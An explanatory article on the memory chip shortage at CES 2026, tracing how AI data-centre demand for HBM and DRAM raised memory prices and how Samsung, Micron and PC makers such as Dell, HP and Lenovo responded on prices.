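# The memory chip shortage at CES 2026

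## How AI data centres left less memory for gadgets by January 2026

CES, the Consumer Electronics Show, is a yearly trade fair in Las Vegas where large brands such as Samsung and LG launch products and small companies try out stranger ideas. The 2026 show ran in the first full week of January.

Artificial intelligence was everywhere on the stands, in smoke alarms, showers and shoe cabinets, according to Dezeen's *Ten gadgets that caught our attention at CES 2026* (2026). It was also why many exhibitors were worried about their next product. Over the autumn of 2025, AI data centre operators bought so much memory, and the few memory chip makers shifted so much production towards them, that makers of phones, PCs and toys could no longer count on getting enough at a price they could afford. The shortage was a hot topic behind the scenes at the fair, according to an AFP report published in The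 Star as *AI gobbling up memory chips essential to gadget makers* (2026).

### Two kinds of memory and two kinds of price

Electronic devices use memory for two jobs. DRAM (dynamic random access memory) is the fast working memory a device uses while it runs programs, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power. A phone stores its photos and apps in flash. When someone opens an app, the phone copies the parts it needs into DRAM, and a phone with little DRAM has to keep closing one app to make room for another. A PC works the same way on a larger scale, with its flash in a solid-state drive (SSD). A toy doll with a dozen recorded phrases needs very little flash, while a robot pet that recognises its owner and answers questions needs much more, as well as DRAM.

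DRAM comes in versions for different machines. PCs and servers use DDR, either the older DDR4 or the newer DDR5. Phones, thin laptops and cars use a low-power version called LPDDR, and graphics cards use GDDR. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Chip factories, known as fabs, make all of these on silicon discs called wafers. Within limits, a DRAM fab can switch its wafers from one version to another.

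Chips also have two prices. A large buyer, such as a phone company, negotiates a contract price with a memory maker, usually for a quarter at a time. Park's *DRAM and NAND Prices Without Rebound* calls this price a key indicator of the market, and Jeong's *DRAM, November Contract Price 'Stable'... NAND Flash Also Unchanged from Previous Month* adds that it mostly moves in the first month of a quarter, when the two sides sign. The spot price is what a buyer pays on the open market for immediate delivery. It can change every day, and small firms without a contract have to pay it.

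Spot and contract prices can differ widely. The 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, which holds one gigabyte, is a benchmark for the trade. Its contract price averaged $6.30 in September 2025 and $7.00 in October, according to Financial News' *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (2025). The research firm TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2025) of 24 September listed the same chip at $5.95 on the spot market, slightly below the contract price, but by 12 November the spot price was $12.18. In its update of 19 November 2025, TrendForce cautioned that contract prices were a better guide to the trend. Few chips were selling at these spot prices because buyers could not keep up with them. Contract prices are therefore closer to what the memory in a big brand's laptop cost, while spot prices show how desperate buyers without contracts were.

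### Why HBM leaves less ordinary DRAM

An AI processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory modules can supply the data. HBM gets round this by putting the memory right beside the processor and making the connection between them very wide. The manufacturer stacks DRAM chips and runs vertical wires through them, which Micron, the American memory maker, compares to a toothpick through a burger. The wires carry power and data from the bottom layer to the top.

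Fabs make HBM from DRAM wafers, as they do laptop memory, so each wafer they assign to HBM is one fewer for the ordinary market. An HBM wafer also yields far fewer bits. The vertical wires and wide interface make each chip larger, so fewer fit on a wafer, and one bad layer can ruin a finished stack.

In 2024 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that HBM3E, then the newest generation of HBM, used about three times the wafer supply of DDR5 "to produce a given number of bits in the same technology node", meaning the same generation of manufacturing process (3DTested, *Micron says high bandwidth memory is sold out for 2024*). He repeated the figure as a "3-to-1 trade ratio" in Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), three weeks before CES, and said that it would rise with later generations of HBM. In June 2026 S&P Global (2026) gave the ratio as more than three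 to one, again citing a Micron executive. All three figures come from Micron, which sells HBM and benefits when its customers believe memory is scarce. The ratio could be somewhat different for the South Korean makers, Samsung and SK Hynix.

Suppose a fab runs 100 wafers a month, all of them DDR5, and each yields one unit of memory. It then moves 10 wafers to HBM. If HBM takes three wafers to yield as many bits as one DDR5 wafer, those 10 yield about 3.3 units, and the fab's total output falls about 6.7%, from 100 units to 93.3. But a laptop maker has no use for HBM, so the supply it can use falls 10%, from 100 units to 90.

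The three-to-one ratio means that each bit of HBM uses three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary memory, not that each HBM wafer displaces three ordinary ones. Moving 10 wafers to HBM therefore leaves 90 units for laptops, not 70. The ratio affects only how much HBM those wafers yield. At four to one, they would yield only 2.5 units and total output would fall by 7.5%, but the laptop maker would still lose 10% of its supply.

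The loss really is threefold when an AI company orders a fixed quantity of HBM, which may be where the misreading comes from. If the order is for as many bits as 10 ordinary wafers hold, a fab with 100 wafers needs 30 of them to fill it, leaving 70 for ordinary memory. Customers measure their demand for HBM in gigabytes, so growth in that demand uses a lot of wafers. Micron expected worldwide HBM sales to grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028.

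Memory makers accepted fewer bits from a wafer because AI customers paid much more for each one. In the second quarter of 2025 HBM3E still cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. If that multiple is per bit, as such comparisons normally are, a wafer with a third of the bits at four times the price brings in about a third more money, before the extra cost of stacking. A 50% rise in the price of DDR5, with HBM unchanged, would wipe out that advantage, because each HBM bit would then sell for only about 2.7 times as much while a wafer would still hold a third as many. TrendForce expected DDR5 to become the more profitable product during 2026.

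Memory makers could not quickly move wafers back to ordinary memory, because Micron, for one, had already agreed price and volume for its entire 2026 supply of HBM. AI servers also hold large amounts of ordinary DDR5 memory. In *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), TrendForce traced the surge of orders in late 2025 to cloud companies that were moving from training AI models to running them for users. For that they also wanted general-purpose servers, with standard memory modules in many sizes. The three-to-one ratio does not apply to those orders, because each gigabyte of DDR5 in a server is one gigabyte that a PC maker did not get. The cloud companies were willing to pay more for it.

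The market research firm IDC, in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), expected the supply of DRAM to grow by 16% in 2026 and that of NAND flash by 17%, which it considered low by historical standards. Micron expected about 20% for both. Gadget makers can still end up with less memory if data centres' demand grows faster than supply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that data centres take 50 of every 100 bits one year and 40% more the next. If total supply grows to 116, data centres take 70 and everyone else gets 46, down from 50.

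Memory makers also could not build new plants quickly. In OPB's *Memory loss* (2025), a tech consultant named Wu estimated that by the end of 2026 they would have expanded as far as their existing plants allowed, and Micron's first new American fab was still more than a year from producing a wafer.

### The market on the eve of the show

Three companies made nearly all the decisions about how much memory was left for gadgets. In the third quarter of 2025, SK Hynix took 33.2% of the world's DRAM revenue, Samsung 32.6% and Micron 25.7%, a combined 91.5%, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25, Micron’s Market Share Climbs* (2025). Samsung regained first place in the fourth quarter with 36%, and the combined share was still above 90%. By the autumn, HBM already accounted for 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM sales, according to Counterpoint Research's *SK hynix tops DRAM market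 for three consecutive quarters* (2025). Its share of the bits the company sold must have been much smaller, because HBM has a higher price per bit.

The makers had also nearly run out of stock by the end of September, so they could sell only what the fabs were producing, and prices rose sharply.

| Date | DDR4 chip, 8 gigabits (spot) | NAND flash chip, 512 gigabits (spot) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | $5.95 | $2.96 |
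| 18 November 2025 | $12.76 | $7.42 |
| 30 December 2025 | $23.75 | $13.06 |
| 7 January 2026 | $25.41 | about $13.72 |
| 14 January 2026 | $27.86 | $15.05 |

TrendForce's update of 31 December 2025 gives the late December prices, and its *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026) gives those for January. The flash price for 7 January is calculated backwards from the 9.68% rise that TrendForce gave for the following week. In the fifteen weeks before the show, the DDR4 chip's price rose to more than four times its September level. The eight chips in a basic 8-gigabyte module would have cost about $48 on the spot market in September and $203 in the week of CES.

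By December, Samsung was winding down production of DDR4 and had refused to postpone the end date, so buyers were competing for the remaining supply. The spot price of newer DDR5 chips rose even more, by 307% from the start of September to mid-November, against 158% for DDR4. TechRadar's *Good news RAM prices seem to have finally stabilized*, using data from the price-comparison site PCPartPicker, shows that the average retail price of a 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit rose from a little over $200 in October to around $800 in December.

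Contract prices rose less, but still steeply. TrendForce found that contract prices for conventional DRAM, meaning everything except HBM, rose by 45–50% in the fourth quarter of 2025. On 5 January, as exhibitors were arriving in Las Vegas, TrendForce forecast in *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) that first-quarter prices would rise a further 55–60% for conventional DRAM and 33–38% for NAND flash. If that forecast held, conventional DRAM that cost $100 in the third quarter of 2025 would cost $225 to $240 in the first quarter of 2026.

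In that forecast, TrendForce expected PC memory prices to rise sharply even though notebook shipments were weakening, because memory makers were cutting supplies to PC companies. It also expected graphics memory prices to rise despite softer demand, because GDDR shares manufacturing processes with DDR5, which had priority for production capacity. It forecast the largest rise, more than 60%, for server DRAM.

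TrendForce attributed the flash shortage to server demand and to flash makers, who were adding capacity cautiously and shifting existing capacity from laptop SSDs to data-centre SSDs. The wafer ratio cannot explain this shortage, because HBM contains no flash. TrendForce forecast that prices for laptop and desktop drives would rise by at least 40%, the steepest increase of any flash product.

These steep forecasts turned out too low. On 2 February, TrendForce (2026) raised its forecast increase in flash prices to 55–60% and said that PC DRAM prices would more than double in a single quarter, a record. PC shipments at the end of 2025 had been stronger than expected, and even the biggest PC brands, which had been promised supply, were running down their stocks. By the end of February, the forecast increase for conventional DRAM was 90–95%. Companies that used the January forecasts to set their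 2026 prices at CES had therefore set them too low.

Access to memory depended on the buyer. At the end of December, the cloud companies and the leading PC and phone brands still had steady stocks, while firms that assemble memory modules faced severe shortages, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025) reported that some memory makers had stopped supplying particular customers, who then had to buy finished modules at a higher price. A start-up that needed only a few thousand chips for a toy was in a poor position to compete.

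Micron reported record revenue of $13.6 billion for the quarter to late November 2025, up from $8.7 billion a year earlier, figures that SpaceDaily's *AI gobbling up memory chips essential to gadget makers* (2026) cited during the show. Sales of DRAM, Micron's main business, grew over the previous quarter almost entirely because prices rose by about 20%. The number of bits it shipped rose only slightly.

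Micron's breakdown by customer is the best direct evidence that gadgets were getting less memory. Its cloud unit raised its prices and shipped more bits. Its unit for phones and PCs shipped fewer bits than in the previous quarter but still had record revenue of $4.3 billion, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 54%, up 17 percentage points. These figures cover one quarter at one company, and not all customers outside the data centre got less, since the unit that serves carmakers and industrial customers shipped more bits than before. Mehrotra told investors that Micron was "disappointed to be unable to meet demand" in any of its markets. Mark Murphy, the chief financial officer, forecast revenue of about $18.7 billion for the next quarter.

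Two weeks before those results, on 3 December, Micron (2025) announced that it would close Crucial, the 29-year-old brand under which it sold memory modules and SSDs to people who build or upgrade their own computers. Shipments would continue until the end of February 2026, and Micron would still honour warranties. Sumit Sadana, the company's chief business officer, said that AI data centres had driven up demand and that Micron wanted to improve supply for its "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". Micron kept selling chips to the companies that make phones and PCs, but closing Crucial took one of the best-known memory brands off the consumer market during the shortage.

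### Was this an ordinary shortage?

The memory business has always gone through booms and busts. A shortage pushes up prices, memory makers spend the profits on new capacity, and prices collapse when that capacity arrives all at once. Anyone who had been through a few of these cycles could reasonably have come to CES planning to wait out this shortage.

IDC argued in December that they should not. For decades, on its account, phones and PCs had been the main reason to make DRAM and flash at all, and the memory makers planned their factories around them. Now the big cloud companies, among them Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, wanted so much HBM that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had turned their limited factory space and their investment budgets towards it. IDC called this "a potentially permanent, strategic reallocation of the world's silicon wafer capacity". It described a zero-sum game,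 in which a wafer that goes into HBM for an Nvidia processor is a wafer denied to the memory of a mid-range phone. (That is the correct one-for-one count. IDC extends it to the SSD in a laptop, which is looser, since fabs do not cut flash from DRAM wafers. There the competition is for factory space and money.)

IDC was right that the makers had chosen their new customers deliberately. Micron's remarks in the same week support this, as the company was negotiating multi-year contracts with specific commitments, which tie up capacity long after a normal boom would have faded. But this does not establish that the change was "permanent". The makers moved because data centres paid better, and their preference could change if prices did. DDR5 was already on its way to earning more than HBM3E, and the capacity stayed with data centres because they wanted DDR5 as well. The case for a lasting change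 therefore depends on how long data centres keep spending, and IDC offered no separate argument about that. Its own conclusion was milder than its headline claim. It foresaw the end of cheap memory "at least in the medium term", and said that the length of the shortage would depend on how fast capacity could expand and how demand rebalanced, which could be said of any cyclical shortage.

According to IDC, memory makes up 15–20% of the cost of the parts in a mid-range phone and 10–15% in an expensive one. A 50% rise in memory prices would therefore add 7.5–10% to the cost of a mid-range phone's parts, and companies selling cheap phones on thin margins cannot absorb such an increase. Apple and Samsung had more room to absorb it because they had cash and supply agreements running one to two years ahead. IDC left its official forecasts unchanged but set out two more pessimistic scenarios for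 2026. In the milder one, the phone market would shrink by 2.9% and the PC market by 4.9%; in the worse one, they would shrink by 5.2% and 8.9%. Average selling prices would rise by between 3% and 8%.

Ten weeks later, IDC judged in *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) that the outlook was already worse than its most pessimistic December scenario.

### More memory in each device

AFP also attributed the shortage partly to the exhibitors themselves, who were adding AI features that raised the amount of memory needed in everything from laptops to smart rings. A program that recognises speech or summarises a message on the device itself has to keep an AI model in working memory while it runs.

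Micron reported that 59% of the flagship phones shipped in the third quarter of 2025 had 12 gigabytes of DRAM, more than twice the proportion of a year earlier, and attributed the increase to AI. Microsoft requires at least 16 gigabytes in the laptops it brands as Copilot+ PCs, and IDC said many of the more expensive machines were moving to 32 or more.

This was surely the smaller of the two causes. Micron attributed the jump in demand forecasts in late 2025 to its customers' plans for AI data centres, and it expected phone sales to grow by only a few per cent that year. Gadget makers also buy less memory when prices rise, which the cloud companies had so far not done. IDC thought the new flagship phones of 2026 would probably stay at 12 gigabytes of memory instead of going to 16. During the week of CES, where companies were demonstrating AI on notebooks, TrendForce already expected PC makers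 to put less memory and smaller drives into some of their models.

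## Samsung warned of dearer phones, televisions and appliances

Samsung earns about a third of the world's DRAM revenue, and it makes phones, televisions and refrigerators that need memory. In the week of CES it presented plans to put AI into almost everything it sells, and two of its executives said memory prices would affect its products. Much of the press treated their remarks as news about one phone, the Galaxy S26, due the following month.

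### The plan for 800 million devices

Roh Tae-moon, usually called TM Roh, became co-chief executive of Samsung Electronics in November 2025 and runs the division that makes phones, televisions and home appliances. On 4 January he opened Samsung's event at the Wynn hotel in Las Vegas with a speech about AI as a companion in daily life. His colleagues then showed a 130-inch television and a refrigerator that recognises food with the help of Google's Gemini AI model. Samsung's (2026) account of the event does not mention the memory shortage.

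It does not mention 800 million devices either. On stage, Roh spoke of the 500 million devices that Samsung ships each year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Noh Taemun* (another spelling of his name). The 800 million figure comes from an interview that Reuters published on 5 January. *Samsung to double mobile devices powered by Google's Gemini to 800 million* (2026) reports that Samsung had brought Gemini-backed features to about 400 million phones, tablets and other mobile products by the end of 2025, and planned to reach 800 million in 2026. The story came out while it was still the night of 4 January in Las Vegas, so the speech and the interview are easy to confuse.

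At a press conference in Las Vegas on 5 January, Roh said he wanted Samsung to sell 400 million products with AI during 2026, including televisions and appliances as well as phones (The Korea Times, *Samsung seeks to connect 400 mil. devices annually with ‘integrated AI experience’*, 2026). Suk's *Samsung to roll out AI across mobile, TVs and appliances* reported that every Galaxy smartphone would have AI, as would 4K televisions and any appliance that can connect to Wi-Fi.

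Samsung's 400 million target covers new AI products of all kinds sold in one year, while its 800 million target covers phones and tablets with "Galaxy AI" features, including those sold earlier. Reaching 800 million meant adding 400 million mobile devices in a year, but the 400 million new products also included refrigerators and other products. If both figures are right, some of the increase must come from software updates to phones that people already own. Those updates need no new memory chips, so the plan would use less memory than one might expect from the headline number.

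### Where Reuters interviewed Roh

Reports differ on where Roh made his best-known remarks on the shortage. Gizmodo's *Samsung CEO Says What We Already Know About the Memory Shortage* places the interview at CES. But Reuters captioned its photo of Roh as taken before an interview at Samsung's headquarters in Suwon, South Korea, on 23 December 2025, and gave the story a Seoul dateline. Reuters also called it his first interview since he became co-chief executive, so the photo cannot be from an earlier one. The caption is much better evidence than a passing phrase in Gizmodo's summary.

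Roh therefore spoke to Reuters nearly two weeks before the show, and before TrendForce forecast on 5 January that DRAM contract prices would rise by more than half in one quarter. His remarks at the press conference in Las Vegas better reflect his view during CES.

### What Roh and Lee said about prices

Roh told Reuters that the shortage was "unprecedented" and that no company could escape it. He said it affected televisions and home appliances as well as phones, and that Samsung was working with partners on longer-term ways to limit the damage. Reuters reported that he did not rule out price increases and called some impact from higher memory prices "inevitable".

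Some retellings changed what Roh called inevitable. Slashdot's *Samsung Co-CEO Says Soaring Memory Chip Prices Will 'Inevitably' Impact Smartphone Costs* applies the word to price increases. This is a stronger claim, because a phone company can also respond to expensive memory by accepting a lower profit or putting less memory in the phone.

At the Las Vegas press conference, Roh said he was "particularly concerned" about the cost of components, above all memory, which would inevitably affect Samsung's products "in one form or another". These quotations come from Asia Business Daily's *Galaxy S26 Expected to See First Price Hike in Over Three Years*, which used AI translation, so the wording may be slightly off. He added that the increase would affect "both shipment volumes and the market". This went further than the Reuters story, in which analysts at IDC and Counterpoint predicted a shrinking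 phone market.

ANI's *Samsung signals Galaxy S26 price hikes amid surging AI chip costs* (2026) quotes Roh as saying that "smartphone price adjustments may be necessary", which is the most direct remark about phone prices but also the least certain. The Indian news agency was relaying a report in The Korea Herald, and much of that report overlaps with the Reuters interview, so the phrase could be a looser version of the same answer.

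Wonjin Lee, Samsung's president and head of global marketing, was blunter in an interview with Bloomberg at CES, published on 7 January. Ahn and Lee quote him in *Samsung warns of price hikes as rising memory costs affect all* as saying that problems with semiconductor supplies were "going to affect everyone". He said Samsung did not want to pass the burden on to consumers, but would reach a point where "we have to actually consider repricing our products". He named no product and gave no date. He was more optimistic about 2026 than about 2025, because he thought AI would persuade people to replace their phones.

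Tom's Guide's *Samsung Galaxy S26 could be more expensive due to RAM shortage* applied Lee's general remark to the next flagship phone. Android Authority's *Samsung warns your next phone and laptop will cost more* (2026) presented a possible price increase as certain. It also described Samsung as already considering new prices, whereas Lee had said it would have to consider them.

The Korean outlet FN News expected the 256-gigabyte Galaxy S26 models to cost 44,000 to 88,000 won more in South Korea, according to TrendForce's *Galaxy S26 Prices in Korea Could Rise by Roughly $30–60* (2026). FN News also thought that Samsung might leave overseas prices unchanged. Samsung said only that it had not settled the price.

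It was still reasonable to expect an increase. Samsung had held the prices of its flagship phones almost steady since 2023, except for the S24 Ultra, and the memory inside them now cost about twice as much as a year earlier. Samsung later raised the price of some S26 models in both the United States and South Korea, according to Arise TV's *Samsung raises prices for some Galaxy S26 models*. The headlines proved correct, but nobody from Samsung had announced an increase at CES.

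### Samsung sells memory and also buys it

On 8 January, during the show, Samsung (2026) forecast sales of about 93 trillion won for the last quarter of 2025 and an operating profit of about 20 trillion won, or $13.8 billion. Operating profit had been 12.17 trillion won in the previous quarter and 6.49 trillion a year earlier. *Samsung smashes profit record on memory boom* (Jo, 2026) reported that no Korean company had ever earned so much in a quarter. Samsung did not break the forecast profit down by division, but market estimates attributed 16 to 17 trillion won to chips and about 2 trillion to phones.

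Those estimates were close to the final results, which Samsung (2026) published on 29 January. Chips earned about four-fifths of the company's operating profit on less than half of its revenue. The table compares those results with those for the third quarter of 2026, from 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*. Amounts are in trillions of won.

| Business | Revenue, Q4 2025 | Operating profit, Q4 2025 | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Operating profit, Q3 2026 |
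|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 44.0 | 16.4 | 147.1 | 106.5 |
| Phones and network equipment | 29.3 | 1.9 | 37.7 | −0.6 |
| Televisions and appliances | 14.8 | −0.6 | 13.9 | −0.2 |
| Whole company | 93.8 | 20.1 | 195.3 | 107.4 |

The whole-company figures also include screens and car electronics, and the 2026 figures for televisions and appliances include medical devices. At the end of 2025, the shortage had not yet clearly hurt Samsung's phone, television and appliance businesses. The company attributed the television and appliance loss mainly to competition, seasonally lower demand for air conditioners and trade conditions, and the weaker phone sales to the fading effect of earlier launches. By the third quarter of 2026, phones were losing money despite higher revenue. 박 lists memory prices first among the causes, which also include raw materials and shipping. Chips earned about 99% of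 the company's profit that quarter.

The 12-gigabyte LPDDR5X memory that Samsung uses in many Galaxy phones cost about $33 early in 2025 and about $70 by late November, according to TrendForce's *Samsung MX Faces Galaxy S26 Cost Pressure* (2025). The extra $37 is nearly 5% of the retail price of an $800 phone. Samsung's phone and network business had an operating margin of about 6.5% in the fourth quarter of 2025. The comparison is rough, since most Galaxy phones cost less than $800 and many have less memory, but it shows how easily memory costs alone could use up that margin.

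Samsung's phone division has to pay Samsung's chip division the market price. According to TrendForce, relying on unnamed sources in the Korean newspaper Sedaily, the two negotiate every quarter. The phone division asked for a contract of more than a year, and the chip division refused but agreed to minimum volumes for 2026. The phone division could therefore count on getting chips, but it did not know what they would cost three months later. IDC, by contrast, believed that supply agreements running one to two years ahead protected Samsung's phones. Both accounts can be true only if those agreements fixed the quantity and left the price open.

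A Samsung spokesperson told SamMobile (2025), a site that covers the company, that reports of the chip division having "rejected certain customer requests" were baseless. The statement did not describe the terms on which the divisions trade, so it neither confirmed nor specifically denied the quarterly arrangement.

The phone division also buys memory from Micron, a competitor. In December it was negotiating with Micron over memory for the S26 and had not yet settled terms with either Micron or Samsung's own chip division, according to a DealSite report that TrendForce cited on 6 January. Farooqui (2025) reported in *TM Roh to take rare CES meeting for securing Galaxy S26 RAM* that Korean media expected Roh to meet Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, on the first day of CES.

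One reader commented under the Slashdot item that Samsung had no need to raise its prices, because it makes the memory itself and its manufacturing costs had not changed. The reader is right that a high internal price costs the company nothing, because when the phone division pays $37 more for a Samsung chip, the money goes to the chip division.

But Samsung could sell that chip to someone else. Suppose it costs $20 to make (an invented figure). Selling it to another phone company would have earned Samsung a profit of $13 early in 2025 and $50 in late November. If the chip division kept charging the phone division $33, the phone would look as profitable as before, but Samsung would be giving up $37 on each one. So it makes sense for Samsung to charge its phone division the market price, and for the phone division to treat the increase as a real cost. When the phone division buys chips from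 Micron, the money leaves Samsung altogether.

Bloomberg's report described Samsung as better placed than competitors that cannot make their own memory, which is true of the company as a whole. Samsung's shares rose 7.5% on the day Reuters published Roh's warning, according to Reuters' *Samsung to double AI mobile devices to 800m units this year* (2026). The agreed minimum gave its phone division an advantage in supply, but the division apparently had little protection on price. Samsung had also helped to cause the problem Roh and Lee described by raising its contract prices for memory by up to 60% late in 2025, as Android Authority noted.

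### More AI needs more memory

Roh's plan for AI is in tension with his warning about memory, because a phone that runs more AI on the device needs more DRAM, which had just doubled in price. At the prices Sedaily reported, increasing a phone's memory from 12 to 16 gigabytes would have added about $11 to its cost in early 2025 and about $23 by late November, assuming the price is proportional to capacity.

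The shortage also threatened the sales that Samsung hoped AI would bring. Wonjin Lee expected people to upgrade to use the new features. But Counterpoint expected the average smartphone price to rise by 6.9% in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily, and some of those people would presumably keep their old phones instead.

Samsung can ease the conflict by running AI features in the cloud. The phone then sends a request to a data centre, where a server runs the model, and the phone needs only enough memory to show the answer. In his speech on 4 January, Roh described a mixture in which the device would handle tasks that call for privacy or an instant response, and the cloud would do the heavy computing. Many of the new refrigerator and robot vacuum features also require a Wi-Fi connection, according to Samsung's announcement. That would be expected if much of their AI ran in a data centre,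 but it isn't proof, because a refrigerator also needs Wi-Fi to send a recipe to an oven.

Cloud features suit the 800 million target particularly well because a two-year-old phone cannot get more memory. Any AI that Samsung adds to it must either fit in the memory it already has or run in the cloud.

Running a model in the cloud still takes memory, because the server has to hold the model in HBM or DDR5. A server can share one copy among many users, while the copy on a phone sits idle for most of the day, so the same model should need less memory in total in the cloud. But the models in data centres are usually far larger than those on phones. If Samsung brings Gemini to another 400 million devices and their owners use it heavily, Google will need more servers, which would add to the memory demand that was making Samsung's phones more expensive.

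Cloud features also cost money each time someone uses them, long after the phone's sale. According to ANI, Samsung was considering charging for some of the more advanced ones, while the core features stayed free for the time being. A subscription would let it recover some of its costs without raising the phone's retail price.

### Other phone and television makers

Samsung's screen-making subsidiary, Samsung Display, sells to many of the companies that make phones and televisions. Its president, Lee Chung, met reporters at the Wynn on 7 January. In Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Display President Lee Chung*, he says that his customers, whom he did not name, often cited rising memory prices and supply difficulties as risks. Some had "no choice but to raise prices", he said, and higher prices would inevitably hurt sales. He expected his own business to suffer too, since a phone maker that pays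 more for memory will try to pay less for screens or order fewer of them.

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, had warned of possible price increases before the show, according to Bloomberg.

LG, Samsung's main Korean rival in televisions and appliances, makes no memory chips, so it had no gains from higher chip prices to offset its increased costs. Its chief executive, Lyu Jae-cheol, briefed Korean reporters in Las Vegas on 7 January. In the summary that LG (2026) released, he promises to improve quality, cost and delivery and to increase investment in future growth by more than 40%, but he does not mention memory. LG chose what to include in the summary, and Lyu may well have taken a question on the subject. In its preliminary fourth-quarter results, LG named American tariffs as the pressure it faced in 2026.

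## PC makers changed prices or withheld them

Lenovo, HP, Dell, Asus and Acer don't make memory chips, so, like LG, they had no chip profits to offset higher memory prices. Before the show opened, most of them had told investors or business customers how they planned to respond, but visitors to the show learned much less about what new laptops would cost.

### What the makers had said before the show

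Dell and HP both held calls with investors on 25 November 2025. On Dell's call, chief operating officer Jeff Clarke called the situation unprecedented and said, "We have not seen costs move at the rate that we've seen" (Dell, 2025). TweakTown's *Dell and Lenovo to raise PC prices by at least 15-20%* (2025) quotes a similar remark he made to Bloomberg that month. Both remarks are about how fast costs were rising, not whether this was the worst shortage he had ever seen. Clarke counted about seven DRAM cycles in the past 40 years and named 2016–17 as the last one of this magnitude.

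He also told investors that paying more would not solve the problem, because "there's not going to be enough parts". He said Dell could normally recover about two-thirds of an increase in component costs within 90 days. He expected Dell to do better this time, partly because scarcity would make it easier to charge higher prices.

Dell began by raising prices on its commercial PCs from 17 December. Windows Central's *Out of our control* (2025) reported on an internal memo of 9 December about increases of up to 30%. The increase depended on the machine's components. According to Particle.news' *Dell to Lift Commercial PC Prices on Dec. 17 Citing Memory Shortages*, a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory went up by $130 to $230 and one with 128 gigabytes by $520 to $765. Dell did not raise consumer PC prices, but commercial customers bring in about 85% of its PC revenue.

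In HP's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Enrique Lores, then chief executive, said memory made up 15–18% of the cost of a typical PC. He expected higher memory prices to have almost no effect before the end of April, because HP had stock on hand, but to reduce PC profits in the six months after that. HP planned to raise prices, find cheaper suppliers and redesign some of its PCs to use less memory. Even with these measures, it estimated that higher memory prices would cost it $0.30 a share over the year, which it included in its earnings forecast of $2.90 to $3.20 a share.

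HP made that estimate when price forecasts were lower. Counterpoint Research then expected memory module prices to rise by 50% through the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025). Six weeks later, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise by 55–60% in the first quarter alone.

Lenovo, the largest PC maker, sounded the most comfortable about its supply. Its chief financial officer, Winston Cheng, said on 24 November that it was holding about 50% more components than usual and had long-term contracts for more (Wu, Ingles and Droulers, 2025, *Lenovo stockpiling PC memory due to ‘unprecedented’ AI squeeze*). A week earlier, the company had said it had enough memory for all of 2026. Cheng wanted to avoid passing on higher costs in the current quarter, but he did not commit to this for 2026, and Lenovo soon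 told customers to expect price increases early that year.

In late December, the Taiwanese company Asus sent out a notice that some prices would rise from 5 January, the week of CES. This made it the first PC maker to raise prices in 2026, according to TrendForce's *ASUS to Raise Prices on Selected PC Lines from Jan. 5* (2025). Asus blamed memory and storage costs but named no products or amounts. Windows Central's *ASUS confirms price increases starting January 5th as component costs surge* describes the notice as an internal document and stresses that it covers only "certain product combinations". The notice refers to "your long-term planning for key IT investments", so its intended readers were probably resellers and business customers.

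Acer, also Taiwanese, announced no date, but both companies had acknowledged to the newspaper Commercial Times that the whole industry now agreed on passing memory costs to buyers.

### The memory bill for one laptop

A buyer cannot tell from HP's percentage how many dollars are at stake. A rough estimate can start from the price that TrendForce reported for late November 2025, about $70 for 12 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, or $5.83 a gigabyte. That was a price for phone memory, but thin laptops use the same type. The table separately applies to it the 55–60% increase that TrendForce forecast in the week of CES and the 98% increase that Consumer Reports (2026) later gave, also from TrendForce, as the upper end of the actual rise that quarter.

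| Memory in the laptop | Late November 2025 | After a rise of 55–60% | After a rise of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 gigabytes | $93 | $145–149 | $185 |
| 32 gigabytes | $187 | $289–299 | $370 |

Under the January forecast, a PC maker would pay $51 to $56 more for the memory in a 16-gigabyte laptop and $103 to $112 more for a 32-gigabyte one. These figures exclude the SSD, which was also getting more expensive, and any margin that the maker or the shop adds.

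Fifty dollars matters on a laptop because PC makers earn very little on each one. If memory is 15–18% of a PC's cost, a 55–60% rise in memory prices adds 8–11% to that cost. HP spends about 80% of its revenue on making what it sells, so the increase would come to roughly 7–9% of revenue, more than its PC business's operating margin of 5.8%. The calculation is rough, because HP's cost figure includes printers and its PC unit also sells services that contain no memory. Still, a PC maker that absorbed the whole increase would probably have made no money on the machine.

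Dell's December surcharges look less greedy when compared with the same prices. At the phone-memory price, 32 gigabytes cost $88 in early 2025 and $99 more by late November. The January forecast would bring the total increase to a little over $200. Dell's surcharge for a 32-gigabyte machine ranges from $130 to $230, so even the lowest surcharge covers the $99 increase, but only one near the top of the range covers the whole expected increase.

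### The Dell XPS prices

The best-known price change of the show was Dell's, on the XPS 14 and XPS 16 laptops. Dell had dropped the XPS brand a year before and brought it back at CES. It first told journalists that the laptops would start at $1,650 and $1,850, about $50 less than the models they replaced. *The PC market braces for an AI-driven storm* (Warren, 2026), an article for The Verge, reports that Dell changed the prices hours before the announcement. When the laptops went on sale in the United States and Canada on 6 January, the cheapest XPS 14 cost $2,050 and the cheapest XPS 16 cost $2,200.

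Some outlets still published the old prices. On 7 January, TechRepublic's *CES 2026* (2026) listed starting prices of $1,649.99 and $1,849.99, so readers that week could find two sets of prices for the same laptops.

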